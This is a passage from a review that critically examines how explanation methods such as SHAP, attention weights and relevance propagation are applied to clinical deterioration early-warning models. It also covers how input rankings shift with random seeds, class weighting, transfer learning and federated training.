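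The spacing of the data also affects the ranking. Over 24 hours, a vital sign on an hourly grid has 24 cells, and a blood test on an eight-hour grid has three. If each vital-sign cell has an attribution of 0.01 and each blood-test cell has 0.05, the vital sign ranks higher by total attribution (0.24 versus 0.15), but the blood test ranks higher by average attribution per cell.

When readings are correlated, their importance scores can depend on how a model handles unrealistic data. Systolic and diastolic pressure move together, so a program that replaces one without the other can create a patient whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second reading. Another adds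 a term that measures any departure from the fixed relation and is always zero in real data. The two models give identical predictions for every real case, but KernelSHAP gave the first reading an importance of 0.00 in one and 0.20 in the other. TimeSHAP and four gradient methods also scored the two models differently. The preprint names FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the closest to avoiding this, because their replacement values stay near realistic data.

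Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. The difference between the two models would matter if a faulty sensor broke the usual relation between the readings, so an engineer testing the software would want to know about the extra term, but it would mislead a clinician with an ordinary patient. Realistic replacements have their own drawback, since they can assign importance to a variable the model never uses because it helps predict one that the model does use.

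The last choice is which patients to average over. Lashen and colleagues used their whole test set. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) applied deep Taylor decomposition to a temporal convolutional network and ranked variables by mean relevance. It averaged only over patients who developed the condition and treated readings from all times alike. A patient's relevance values add up to the predicted score, so their total is three times as large for a patient with a risk of 0.9 as for one with a risk of 0.3. The ranking therefore mostly describes patients who became ill and whom the model had rated as high-risk. It excludes false alarms, which are most of the alarms on a typical ward.

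## What have published deterioration models shown to clinicians?

Developers of deterioration models have used only a few of these methods, and some of the best-tested models come with no explanation. Developers who do provide one usually measure the model's accuracy on thousands of patients but judge the explanation by whether it looks sensible to a few doctors or to themselves.

### Leaving staff to find the reason

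*An Algorithm Based on Deep Learning for Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kwon et al., 2018) introduced the Korean deep learning-based early warning system (DEWS), a recurrent network that uses systolic pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature from the previous eight hours. The study covered 52,131 patients at two hospitals. The team trained the network on records up to January 2017 and tested it on the following six months.

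At equal sensitivity, the network raised 82.2% fewer alarms than MEWS but only 13.5% fewer than a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. Most of the reduction therefore came from replacing MEWS, which performed poorly in these hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.603, compared with 0.850 for the network and 0.780 for the random forest. *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs* (Su, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) lists MEWS results from six earlier studies, of which 0.603 is the lowest and 0.750 the highest. A model's advantage over MEWS thus depends a good deal on the hospital.

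When the developers later tested the Korean DEWS in five hospitals, they conceded that a rapid response team would sometimes not know why the model had raised an alarm. They argued that reviewing the patient usually reveals the reason, and that a model with fewer false alarms leaves the team more time to do this. The first argument is believable for a patient with a pulse of 140, but less so for an early alarm, when the readings still look ordinary to staff. Early alarms are much of the model's appeal. Staff who review a patient may also find a good reason for concern that did not affect the score.

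### Pointing to a moment in the record

The Oxford DEWS of 2019, an unrelated model with the same acronym, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest, death or unplanned admission to intensive care. Its developers used vital signs from patients admitted to Oxford's hospitals between 2014 and 2018, training the model on 45,314 measurements and testing it on 359,481. To explain the predicted risk, an attention layer built into the network marks the earlier parts of the record most closely associated with it. DeepSOFA, a recurrent model for intensive care, highlights time steps in a similar way.

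Knowing that the network gave most weight to the previous evening could prompt a doctor to look at what happened then. But attention weights are weak evidence of what drove a score, for the reasons given earlier. The Oxford network also estimates values between measurements, so it may highlight a moment when nobody examined the patient.

The Oxford DEWS was modestly more accurate than NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.866. This margin is much narrower than the Korean one, partly because the Oxford team compared its model with a stronger baseline. The developers argued that the model would be easy to deploy because it was accurate and interpretable. But a test on stored vital signs can't show whether ward staff can use the attention weights.

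### Ten inputs for one patient

The Danish xAI-EWS offers clinicians more than either DEWS does. Lauritsen and colleagues built it from 163,050 hospital admissions among 66,288 adults in four municipalities, with separate models for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. Emergency doctors chose the 33 inputs (27 laboratory results and six vital signs). They kept the list short so that clinicians and engineers could discuss the explanations, and the team accepted that a larger model might have been more accurate.

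For each patient, the system plots the ten inputs with the highest mean relevance over the past 24 hours. Each reading is a dot, sized by its relevance and coloured by where its value falls in the whole dataset: red for the top 5%, blue for the bottom 5% and purple near the middle. In one published example, a patient had a sepsis risk of 76.2%, and the most relevant inputs were a high respiratory rate, a high pulse and low albumin (a blood protein). The respiratory rate and pulse did not rise towards the end of the window, but their dots grew because the model gave more weight to recent readings. A clinician would be wrong to read the larger dots as a sign that the patient was getting worse.

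The plot also doesn't show which inputs lowered the estimated risk. Lauritsen and colleagues used a version of relevance propagation that passes relevance only along positive contributions, because this produces simpler pictures. If a normal lactate lowered the estimated risk, it would therefore look the same as a lactate the model had ignored. At the final step, from the first layer of the network back to the inputs, the rule divides relevance according to the squares of the connection weights. It doesn't use the readings themselves, so an abnormal value doesn't get a larger share of the relevance at that step for being abnormal.

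Some of the agreement with medical knowledge was inevitable. The kidney model associated high creatinine and a low filtration rate with kidney injury. The researchers had defined kidney injury as a rise in creatinine, and laboratories normally estimate the filtration rate from creatinine, so the explanation partly restates the definition of the outcome. For the lung model, "injury" meant the start of breathing support through a mask, which is a decision by staff, like a transfer to intensive care.

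Lauritsen and colleagues repeatedly discussed their results with clinicians from an emergency department to make sure the models had learned at least some relationships that doctors already accepted. This is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, but it means that agreement between the finished explanations and accepted medical knowledge isn't independent confirmation, because the developers had worked towards it. Emergency doctors then judged the explanations by inspecting them. The researchers did not test whether clinicians given the plot understood the prediction better, spotted more of the model's mistakes or treated patients differently, and they left comparisons with other explanation methods for later work.

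How the explanations should be interpreted also depends on how accurate the score is at the time of the alarm. The model's AUROC was 0.92 and its AUPRC 0.43 at the onset of sepsis, but they were 0.80 and 0.08 twenty-four hours earlier, when a warning would be most useful. The display would still show ten ranked inputs for each of the many false alarms raised that early.

DeepAISE, an American recurrent model that predicts sepsis in intensive care, similarly updates its risk estimate every hour and identifies the inputs that contributed most to it. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.90 in their own patients and 0.87 in a second group, and compared it with other models on accuracy and false alarms.

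### Agreement with the literature

Na Pattalung and colleagues trained and tested their recurrent model of death in intensive care on three large American databases, a broader base than most models have. The model takes seven vital signs and 16 laboratory results, and its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. SHAP values show how much each variable contributed in each time window. The team's evidence for these explanations is that the important inputs matched factors that earlier research had linked to deterioration and death, and that the results were similar across the databases.

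The match is weaker evidence than it seems. With help from critical care experts, the team had restricted the inputs to variables that conventional scores already use, so any ranking would put a recognised risk factor first. The similarity across databases is better evidence, though two of the three databases come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years.

How the team framed the prediction also limits what a bedside doctor can learn from the explanations. The model received the hours before death or the last measurement for patients who died, and the hours before leaving intensive care for survivors. The SHAP values therefore describe what distinguishes the end of a fatal stay from the end of one the patient survived. A doctor treating a patient in the middle of a stay doesn't know how or when it will end, and the readings that distinguish a dying patient from one about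 to leave may not be the ones that give early warning.

Readers can easily mistake one explanation method for another. Lauritsen and colleagues borrowed the layout of their summary plots from the SHAP software but stated that they had not used it to calculate the explanations. Na Pattalung and colleagues nevertheless described that study as an application of SHAP. If researchers in the field can misidentify the method behind a plot, a nurse looking at a similar plot can't be expected to know which comparison it represents.

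### The children's model gains an explanation

After its adult system, the Korean group developed a version for children, pDEWS, and the two main papers on it differ on explanation. Park, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a deep-learning-based pediatric early warning system*, studied 50,019 children admitted to the general wards of one Seoul hospital. The model uses the last 20 sets of five vital signs: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. In the later admissions set aside for validation, its AUROC was 0.923 for cardiac arrest (37 cases) and 0.911 for unplanned transfer to intensive care.

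The team compared pDEWS with a reduced version of the children's hand-computed score, which had an AUROC of 0.769 for cardiac arrest. They had removed capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin) and level of consciousness because they considered them too subjective, and oxygen therapy and fluids because these reflect staff decisions. Leaving these out makes the comparison fairer to pDEWS, which had none of that information, but it also means pDEWS beat a score that lacked several of its usual bedside observations.

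Park and colleagues gave no explanation of their model because they doubted that any method they knew for explaining neural networks could summarise what was happening inside their LSTM. They suggested that with only five vital signs, staff might "guess intuitively the reason for prediction", and they called clear interpretability a problem for the future.

*Multicenter validation of a deep-learning-based pediatric early-warning system* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2022) was a larger test by a team that included several of the same researchers. It covered 28,758 children at five hospitals, among whom there were 34 cardiac arrests and 291 unplanned transfers. The model's AUROC for either event was 0.892. Its AUPRC was 0.093, which is low in absolute terms but about three times that of the reduced hand-computed score. This time the paper reported feature importance, as mean absolute SHAP values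 for each vital sign and each of the 20 time steps.

The new analysis did not resolve the doubt expressed a year earlier. Shin and colleagues didn't test whether SHAP described the LSTM correctly, and they didn't discuss which vital sign came first or whether the order made clinical sense. They wrote that the analysis could "partially explain" the model and that it improved the model's reliability. The first claim is fair, but the second doesn't follow, because calculating SHAP values doesn't change the model's predictions. The published values are averages over the validation data, and nothing in the paper suggests that the hospitals displayed values for individual children.

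Gaps in the data make even the averages hard to interpret. The supplementary table of Shin's *Multicenter validation of pDEWS* shows that about 51% of the blood pressure values were missing, along with 38% of the heart and respiratory rates and 21% of the temperatures. At the original hospital, no vital sign in the model was missing in more than 0.3% of cases. The program filled each gap with the most recent earlier value, so more than half of the blood pressures in the SHAP analysis were copies or other substitutes. As described earlier, such copies can make a real measurement look unimportant, which makes a chart by time step especially unreliable.

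The two papers do contain something a clinician could use directly, which is a table of what happens at each alarm threshold. The table for the five hospitals includes these results:

| Alarm threshold | Share of event readings caught | Share of alarms that were true | Alarms a day per 1,000 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.9% | 5.6% | 201 |
| 70 | 45.2% | 9.7% | 82 |
| 90 | 10.5% | 20.9% | 8 |
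| 95 | 3.1% | 30.0% | 1 |

Shin and colleagues favoured a threshold of 90, at which the model misses nearly nine in ten of the readings taken in the day before an event. The last row also shows that the score isn't a percentage risk, since only 30% of the readings scoring 95 or more preceded an event. The team had duplicated the rare event data to balance the classes in training, which probably contributed to this mismatch. Lauritsen and colleagues tried the same technique on the Danish model and found that it spread the output probabilities over a wider range without improving performance. Shin and colleagues described the calibration as acceptable because the share of events rose with the score, but a clinician could easily take "95" to mean that an event is almost certain. A sentence on the screen explaining that the score isn't a percentage risk might help more than a SHAP chart.

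### Five inputs from 48 hours

Su and colleagues tried to make a model simpler instead of explaining a complicated one. Their time series early warning score, TEWS, is an LSTM that predicts cardiac arrest. They developed it at a community hospital in Taiwan, where staff measure vital signs two or three times a day. They divided each patient's record into eight-hour windows, each containing five vital signs. The study included 16,865 adult admissions and 118 cardiac arrests, 37 of them in the validation set.

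TEWS performed better when it had more of a patient's history. With a single eight-hour window, its AUROC was 0.688, little better than MEWS (0.649) and worse than logistic regression (0.721). Its AUROC rose to 0.762 with 24 hours of data and 0.808 with 48 hours. This is good evidence that earlier readings contain useful information, which a sequence model is designed to use. It also means that TEWS has little advantage on a patient's first day in hospital, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

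Su and colleagues then looked for the most useful of the 30 values in the 48-hour record. They used sequential backward selection, which starts with every input and repeatedly removes the one whose loss harms the model's performance least. Five values remained: the latest respiratory rate, the latest systolic pressure, and the heart rate in the latest window and in two windows more than a day old. Using only these five raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.875.

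Discarding 25 of 30 inputs can improve a network trained on few events, because such a network can pick up accidental patterns in the extra data. The measured result can also improve because the inputs were chosen on the same patients used to measure it. Su and colleagues don't state which data they used to select the inputs, but they do state that they used the validation set to determine the parameters of TEWS, so it was not an untouched test either way. Backward selection from 30 inputs to five tries 450 combinations if it considers every removal at each step. With 37 arrests, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.81 is about 0.04 when each patient counts once, so one of the 450 combinations could easily look good by chance. The figure of 0.875 needs confirmation on new patients before anyone relies on it.

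The same doubt applies to the choice of inputs. Su and colleagues concluded from the three heart rates that remained after backward selection that the trend in heart rate matters more than its absolute value. This may be true, and a doctor would find it plausible, but backward selection shows only that the combination predicted well. It doesn't show how the network used the three values, and it can discard an important reading because another one carries the same information.

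The results also don't support the claim that TEWS outperformed the other methods on the five inputs. AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, had a higher AUROC (0.958) and a higher AUPRC than TEWS. Such a large lead for a simpler method is another reason to doubt the test. The comparison group also made the task easier because it excluded everyone who had stayed in intensive care. The models had to distinguish patients whose hearts stopped from patients who had never been ill enough for intensive care, but a ward team spends much of its time on patients between those extremes.

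When staff had measured a vital sign more than once in an eight-hour window, the program kept the highest value. That is usually the most worrying reading for heart rate, but often the most reassuring one for blood pressure. A patient whose systolic pressure fell from 120 to 80 and who was treated within the same window would enter the model at 120 or above. A clinician who saw "latest systolic pressure" on the final list of important inputs would not know that it meant the highest reading in the window.

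### What reaches the ward

DeepCARS is the commercial successor to the Korean DEWS. South Korea's drug safety ministry approved it as a medical device in 2021, and Cho and colleagues ran it alongside MEWS and NEWS in four hospitals. Its dashboard shows rapid response teams the alerts and the current value of each score. The teams helped design the dashboard, and they click a button to record what they did about an alert. Their paper describes no attribution, ranking or other explanation of why a DeepCARS score is high.

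The team can still see the NEWS value on the same screen, and anyone can trace the points that make it up. When both scores are high, the NEWS points suggest a reason for concern, although the DeepCARS score may be high for a different reason. When only the DeepCARS score is high, NEWS doesn't help explain it, and these are the patients who are supposed to justify using the model. Fifteen hours before an event, DeepCARS had flagged 38.7% of the patients who went on to have one and NEWS had flagged 26.5%, so at least 12% of these patients had a DeepCARS alarm without a NEWS alarm.

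A DeepCARS score of 95 corresponds to the usual alarm threshold of 5 points on MEWS or NEWS, not to a 95% risk.

DeepCARS uses the patient's age and the timing of measurements as well as vital signs, so adding a list of important vital signs would not cover all its inputs. Cho and colleagues present age and timing as an advantage over TEWS, which uses neither. But the timing can reflect a nurse's concern, so a doctor who treats the alarm as an independent second opinion could count that concern twice. A useful explanation would reveal this overlap.

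VC-MAES, from the South Korean company AITRICS, also gives ward staff a single score for the risk of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next six hours. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the American company whose electronic record system many hospitals use, displays a score from 0 to 100 and lets staff open a list of the factors that contributed to it. This list is the best-known explanation in routine use. The index is a regression model, which is easier to explain than a deep network because the contributions come from the model's own weights and need no separate attribution method.

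Newer research models take in more kinds of data, which makes them harder to explain. TECO, a transformer published in 2025, predicts death in intensive care and slightly outperformed the Epic index in patients with COVID-19. Its developers reported that its most influential inputs made clinical sense, much as Na Pattalung and colleagues had reported for their model in 2021. Sadanandan's 2026 model combines the hourly chart with radiology reports. A ranking of vital signs covers only part of its input, and a clinician would also want to know which finding in the radiology report mattered and whether a doctor had already acted on it.

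### Why the published rankings can't be combined

The table below lists what several published models show clinicians, including rankings of vital signs. The last row covers the decision trees by Lashen and colleagues, which are included because readers often compare rankings of this kind with those of deep models.

| Model | Outcome | Inputs available | Method | Leading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
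| xAI-EWS, sepsis | Sepsis | 6 vital signs, 27 laboratory results | Deep Taylor decomposition, one patient | Respiratory rate, pulse, albumin |
| xAI-EWS, kidney | Acute kidney injury | The same 33 | Deep Taylor decomposition, mean over affected patients | Creatinine and filtration rate, both in the top ten |
| pDEWS | Cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer, in children | 5 vital signs, age, time | Mean absolute SHAP | Charted by vital sign and time step, with none singled out in the text |
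| TEWS | Cardiac arrest | 5 vital signs in each of 6 windows | Backward selection | Heart rate (three windows), latest respiratory rate, latest systolic pressure |
| Abu Dhabi decision trees | Intensive care or death | Ward observations | Mean absolute SHAP | Temperature, respiratory rate |

Respiratory rate appears in three of the table's five rows, and Su and colleagues cite earlier work that found it among the main predictors, along with heart rate, age and systolic pressure. Doctors have long regarded fast breathing as an early sign of serious illness, so the result is credible. The table adds little evidence for that belief, though, because the rows concern different questions.

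A ranking can include only the inputs the model received. Oxygen saturation and level of consciousness are missing from the TEWS row because Su and colleagues didn't supply them, and albumin could appear only in a model with laboratory results. The TEWS ranking is therefore not evidence that consciousness matters less than heart rate.

The models differ in the outcomes they predict as much as in their inputs, and the outcome affects which inputs rank highest. Creatinine ranks highest when the outcome is a change in creatinine. Temperature may rank high when the outcome is mostly a doctor's decision to transfer a patient, since a high fever can prompt that decision, and lower when the outcome is cardiac arrest. Models for children also differ from those for adults because they have to combine each heart rate with the child's age.

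Even with the same outcome and inputs, the methods would measure different things. Backward selection finds a small group of inputs that predict well together, so it tends to drop one of two similar readings. Mean absolute SHAP would usually divide the importance between them. Deep Taylor decomposition, as Lauritsen and colleagues applied it, counts only contributions towards illness. TEWS also treats each time window as a separate input, which gives heart rate three of the five places, whereas a ranking by vital sign would list it once. If heart rate ranked first in one product and fifth in another, doctors couldn't tell from the rankings alone whether the two models disagreed about their patients.

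## Does the ranking change when the model is trained differently?

To find out how training affects a ranking, a developer has to keep the outcome, inputs and attribution method fixed and change only how the model is trained. The developer could, for example, use a new random seed, give rare events more weight, train on data from other hospitals, or start from another model's weights.

Developers usually read agreement between the resulting rankings as a sign that the model has learned physiology, and disagreement as a sign of local habits or noise. Na Pattalung and colleagues cited similar results across three databases as evidence that their model had learned physiology. In *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records*, Rajendran, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied models of kidney injury and sepsis at seven American hospitals. They took inputs that ranked high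 at nearly every hospital as generally useful, and linked inputs that ranked high at only a few to local treatment habits.

Both readings can be wrong. Two models may agree because they share a definition of the outcome, a practice common to all the hospitals, or the same starting weights. They may also disagree when the patients and hospitals are the same, because two inputs carry the same information and each model happened to rely on a different one. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how much the ranking changes when a model is retrained without any meaningful change.

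### Measuring agreement

Suppose two models rank five vital signs like this:

| Vital sign | Rank in model A | Rank in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 1 | 2 |
| Pulse | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature | 4 | 5 |
| Oxygen saturation | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation uses d, the difference between an input's two ranks, and n, the number of inputs:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / { n(n² − 1) }

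Four vital signs have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation is based on pairs. The two models order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way and two in opposite ways, so it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same three inputs are in both top threes, but a different vital sign ranks first in each. A paper could truthfully report these results as a strong correlation, the same top three or a disagreement about first place.

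Five inputs also give little statistical power. They have only 120 possible rankings, and eight of those have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. Fourteen rankings, or 12%, have a Kendall correlation of 0.6 or more, and two unrelated rankings would share the same top three inputs, in any order, one time in ten. With 20 inputs, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A larger dataset doesn't solve this problem for a model like pDEWS, because more patients make each rank more certain but don't increase the number of vital signs being ranked.

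Researchers also have no common standard for what counts as good agreement. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 brain-imaging studies, reports that 62 never tested whether their explanations were robust. Three compared models trained on different datasets and concluded that the explanations were stable. One of these based its conclusion on a correlation of 0.59 between attention maps, although individual regions can still differ considerably at that level of correlation.

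Spearman's and Kendall's correlations also count a swap at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom, although clinicians mostly look at the top. They ignore the size of the gaps too, so swapping inputs with importances of 0.101 and 0.100 counts the same as swapping inputs with importances of 0.30 and 0.05. For a particular pair of inputs, a more informative measure is the flip rate, the share of retrained models that reverse their order. It is close to zero when the order is stable and 50% when the order is random.

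### A new random seed

The clearest measurement for an LSTM comes from aircraft engines, not patients. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on NASA's turbofan data to predict how long an engine would keep running. They used integrated gradients and occlusion to divide each prediction among the individual sensor readings. When they added random noise equal to 5% of each sensor's usual spread, the ranking of the readings barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. When they retrained the same LSTM from a second seed, the correlation on the same 40 test engines was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

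An explanation can therefore withstand small measurement errors and still depend heavily on the random seed used in training. A developer who runs only the noise test will miss this dependence. The result comes from only two seeds, and the correlations cover single readings at single times. Averaging over time and over engines would probably make a ranking of whole sensors steadier. But clinicians also see explanations of single predictions, so the less favourable figure for single readings is relevant to them.

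The closest clinical equivalent is *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022), from a Durham University group unconnected with the Salford study. The group retrained networks on health records and other biological data, changing only the random seed or the order of the training examples. The SHAP explanations differed between copies. The group then trained several copies together and penalised them whenever a second network could identify which copy had produced an explanation. On MIMIC-IV, a large set of records from a Boston hospital, this raised the group's consistency score from 0.024 to 0.101. Even the improved score is low, though it can't be compared with the engine results because it isn't a rank correlation.

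*Early identification of ICU patients at risk of complications* (Amador, Saturnino and colleagues, 2022) also built the stability of explanations into model training. This may give clinicians a steadier display, but if developers reward copies of a model for agreeing, the copies' agreement is no longer independent evidence that they learned the same physiology.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares LSTMs that predict kidney injury from hospital records and differ only in their random seed. The researchers shifted the time of day in the records, changed which blood tests appeared to have been ordered, and noted which risk decisions changed. The number of changed decisions depended on the seed, and the changes mostly affected different patients from one model to another. The models evidently relied on the timing and the tests in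 different ways.

Neither clinical study ranked vital signs across seeds in a model for general wards. The Durham group compared attributions on tabular data, and the kidney study compared the decisions of sequence models rather than their attributions. The size of the effect on general wards is therefore unknown, though it would be surprising if it were negligible.

Some of the disagreement between two rankings may come from the explanation method, because KernelSHAP uses a random sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this effect from that of retraining by changing only the model's seed or only the explainer's. Retraining usually caused more disagreement on two small datasets, while SHAP's random sampling caused more on two larger ones. Hospital datasets have many records but few events, so it isn't obvious which pattern they would follow. A developer can find out with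 little effort by explaining the same model twice with different explainer seeds.

Training on a different period also changes the ranking. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* reports tests of six tree-based methods that predict blood glucose, each trained on successive stretches of data. The average Spearman correlation between the resulting SHAP rankings ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, but the most recent glucose readings still consistently appeared near the top. A short list of the top inputs may therefore be more reliable than the full ranking.

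### Why correlated inputs have no settled order

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can meet three demands at once:

- It is *faithful* if it places one input above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking holds for every retrained version of the model.
- It is *complete* if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

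To prove this, suppose one trained version of a model relies more on systolic pressure than on mean pressure, and another version does the reverse. A complete ranking has to place one of the two pressures higher, say systolic. A stable ranking keeps that order for both versions, so it is unfaithful to the version that relies more on mean pressure.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce models that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and give conditions that guarantee it. The two inputs must be correlated and interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged. Training must involve some randomness and have no built-in bias toward either input. Under these conditions, each order occurs half the time. Vital signs are seldom interchangeable in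 this strict sense, so for most pairs the theorem doesn't predict an even split. Its definition of stability is also strict, because a single model with a different ranking is enough to violate it.

Caraker and colleagues measured how often the order flips in practice by training boosted decision trees from 50 seeds on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. Two measurements of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped in only 2% because one input was clearly more important. Highly correlated inputs therefore have an unstable order only if they are also about equally important.

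These flip rates partly reflect differences in the patients used, because each seed also came with a different split into training and test data. With varying splits, 162 of the 435 pairs of inputs flipped more than 10% of the time. When the researchers fixed the training and test sets, the number fell by more than a third to 102, which is still nearly a quarter of all pairs.

Neural networks did worse, with 380 of the 435 pairs passing the 10% mark across 20 small networks trained on the same dataset. To check whether KernelSHAP was responsible, the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different random reference samples, and only 47 pairs passed the mark. Most of the instability therefore came from training, at least on this small dataset.

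A simple formula links the flip rate to two quantities that a developer can measure. Let Δ be the average gap in importance between two inputs, and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap equals its own standard deviation, about 16% of retrained models reverse the order. If the gap is twice as large, about 2% do. In 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula worked well except for the smallest gaps, where it predicted more flips than occurred.

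In a deterioration model, the inputs most likely to swap ranks are those that measure nearly the same thing, such as systolic and diastolic pressure, or the pulse at ten and eleven o'clock. In simulated time series, Caraker and colleagues found that a raw value and its five-step average swapped places in half the comparisons. Respiratory rate and temperature overlap much less, so their order could be quite stable. A developer can avoid many meaningless swaps by giving blood pressure a single entry in the ranking, provided the program calculates the importance of the whole group directly.

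Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importances over many retrained models and reporting ties. In simulations, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. But the order of tumour perimeter and area still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had only 50 models to draw from. An average also describes many models, whereas the alarm on the ward comes from one. If that model relies mostly on diastolic pressure, a display built from the average would misdescribe it.

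### Giving rare events more weight

Because deterioration is rare, developers often adjust training to emphasize it. Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on events. Oversampling, used in pDEWS, repeats the event records, and a variant called SMOTE creates artificial patients by blending similar real ones.

Giving events more weight in training can reorder a ranking even when the model learns the same relationships. In an idealised model, giving events 20 times the weight multiplies the predicted odds by 20. A predicted risk of 2% becomes 29%, where the S-shaped output curve is about ten times steeper, and a risk of 50% becomes 95%, where the curve is more than five times flatter. Gradient-based attributions therefore grow for the low-risk patient and shrink for the high-risk one, so inputs that matter mainly among low-risk patients rise in the ranking. Developers can avoid this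 by calculating attributions on the log-odds, the model's output before the final curve, where the weighting only adds a constant.

Rebalancing can also damage what the model learns. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida predicted death in hospital and found that applying SMOTE separately in each care unit lowered the AUROC by up to 0.074. In *Assessing optimal methods for transferring machine learning models* (2023), Millarch, Bonde and colleagues trained neural networks on Danish trauma patients and obtained an AUROC of 0.974 with class weighting and 0.906 with SMOTE. However, their test set contained only 22 deaths, and the confidence intervals overlap. Neither study compared the input rankings with and without SMOTE.

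The rarity of events alone appears to make the ranking less stable. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when events and non-events were equally common, and all 20 were unstable once non-events outnumbered events by five to one. The ratio is far more extreme on a general ward. Deleting a tenth of the values at random had a similar effect, raising the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. The simulated inputs were strongly correlated, so these counts overstate the problem for vital signs that are less correlated. But both effects are plausible, because data with few events or many missing values rule out fewer of the possible models.

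### Starting from another hospital's model

A hospital with few patients of its own can use transfer learning, which means taking a model trained elsewhere and continuing to train it on local records. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for the intensive care unit of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*. They trained boosted decision trees and a simple neural network on 6,891 patients from Boston, then continued training on records from a set of 453 local patients. They had also tried an LSTM but did not choose it for the transfer, so the transfer results don't come from a sequence model.

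| Training data | Decision trees, AUROC | Neural network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ruijin only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Boston, then Ruijin | 0.93 | 0.93 |

These figures are for predictions four hours before sepsis, tested on Ruijin patients. Most of the improvement came from using local data, and the Boston records added only 0.01. Because the transferred model and the purely local one are almost equally accurate, Ruijin is a promising place to test whether they rely on the same inputs.

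The published comparison covers accuracy much better than explanations. The main text shows a single SHAP ranking, the top 20 inputs of the decision trees at four hours, and a supplement extends the charts to the neural network. The main text includes no ranking from before the transfer, so readers can't see there what local training changed. Several leading inputs, including antibiotics and respiratory rate, relate to definitions of sepsis or of general inflammation, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of good interpretability. But their definition of sepsis required a suspected infection, and doctors give antibiotics when they suspect one. Antibiotics would probably rank high in both Boston and Shanghai for that reason, and the agreement would be weak evidence about physiology.

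Part of a transferred model's ranking also comes from the original model. Chen and colleagues first froze three of the network's six layers during local training, then unfroze them. Where the 453 patients provide little evidence, the weights are likely to stay near their Boston values. The transferred ranking may therefore resemble the original only because local training changed it little. The same caution applies to pDEWS, which started from the adult model's weights. To show that children's and adults' models agree independently, its developers would have to train another copy from random weights on children alone.

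Millarch and colleagues described the leading inputs of local, imported and transferred models, using data on 979,008 American and 1,534 Danish trauma patients. In the transferred neural network, the leading inputs for predicting death were age, overall injury severity and level of consciousness. In the imported model, they were consciousness, injury severity and blood pressure, with age lower down, and the local model's list was similar. Transfer may not be the reason age ranked higher in the neural network, because the algorithms and importance measures also differed, and either could have moved age up the list. The imported model was a random forest and the local one used AdaBoost. The researchers measured importance in both by how well each input split the data, but used SHAP for the neural network.

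### Local, pooled and federated training

Hospitals can also train a model together. In pooled training, one model learns from all their records. In federated training, each hospital keeps its records, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends the weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round.

Rajendran and colleagues compared pooled and federated training with purely local training at seven hospitals, using logistic regression and simple neural networks. The models had 354 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs and drugs. For each input, the researchers counted the hospitals whose local models ranked it among the 100 most important. Creatinine, maximum glucose and total urine output were among the inputs that ranked this high at most hospitals. Inputs important at only a few hospitals tended to be drugs or demographic details. The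 pooled and federated models relied less on these locally important inputs.

The data only partly support interpreting the shared inputs as physiology and the local ones as habit. The hospitals did treat patients differently, with only 22 drugs in use at all seven. But creatinine ranks first partly because it helps define the outcome, as in the Danish kidney model. Ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, was also a widely shared input, and it more likely reflects a common prescribing habit than a cause of kidney injury.

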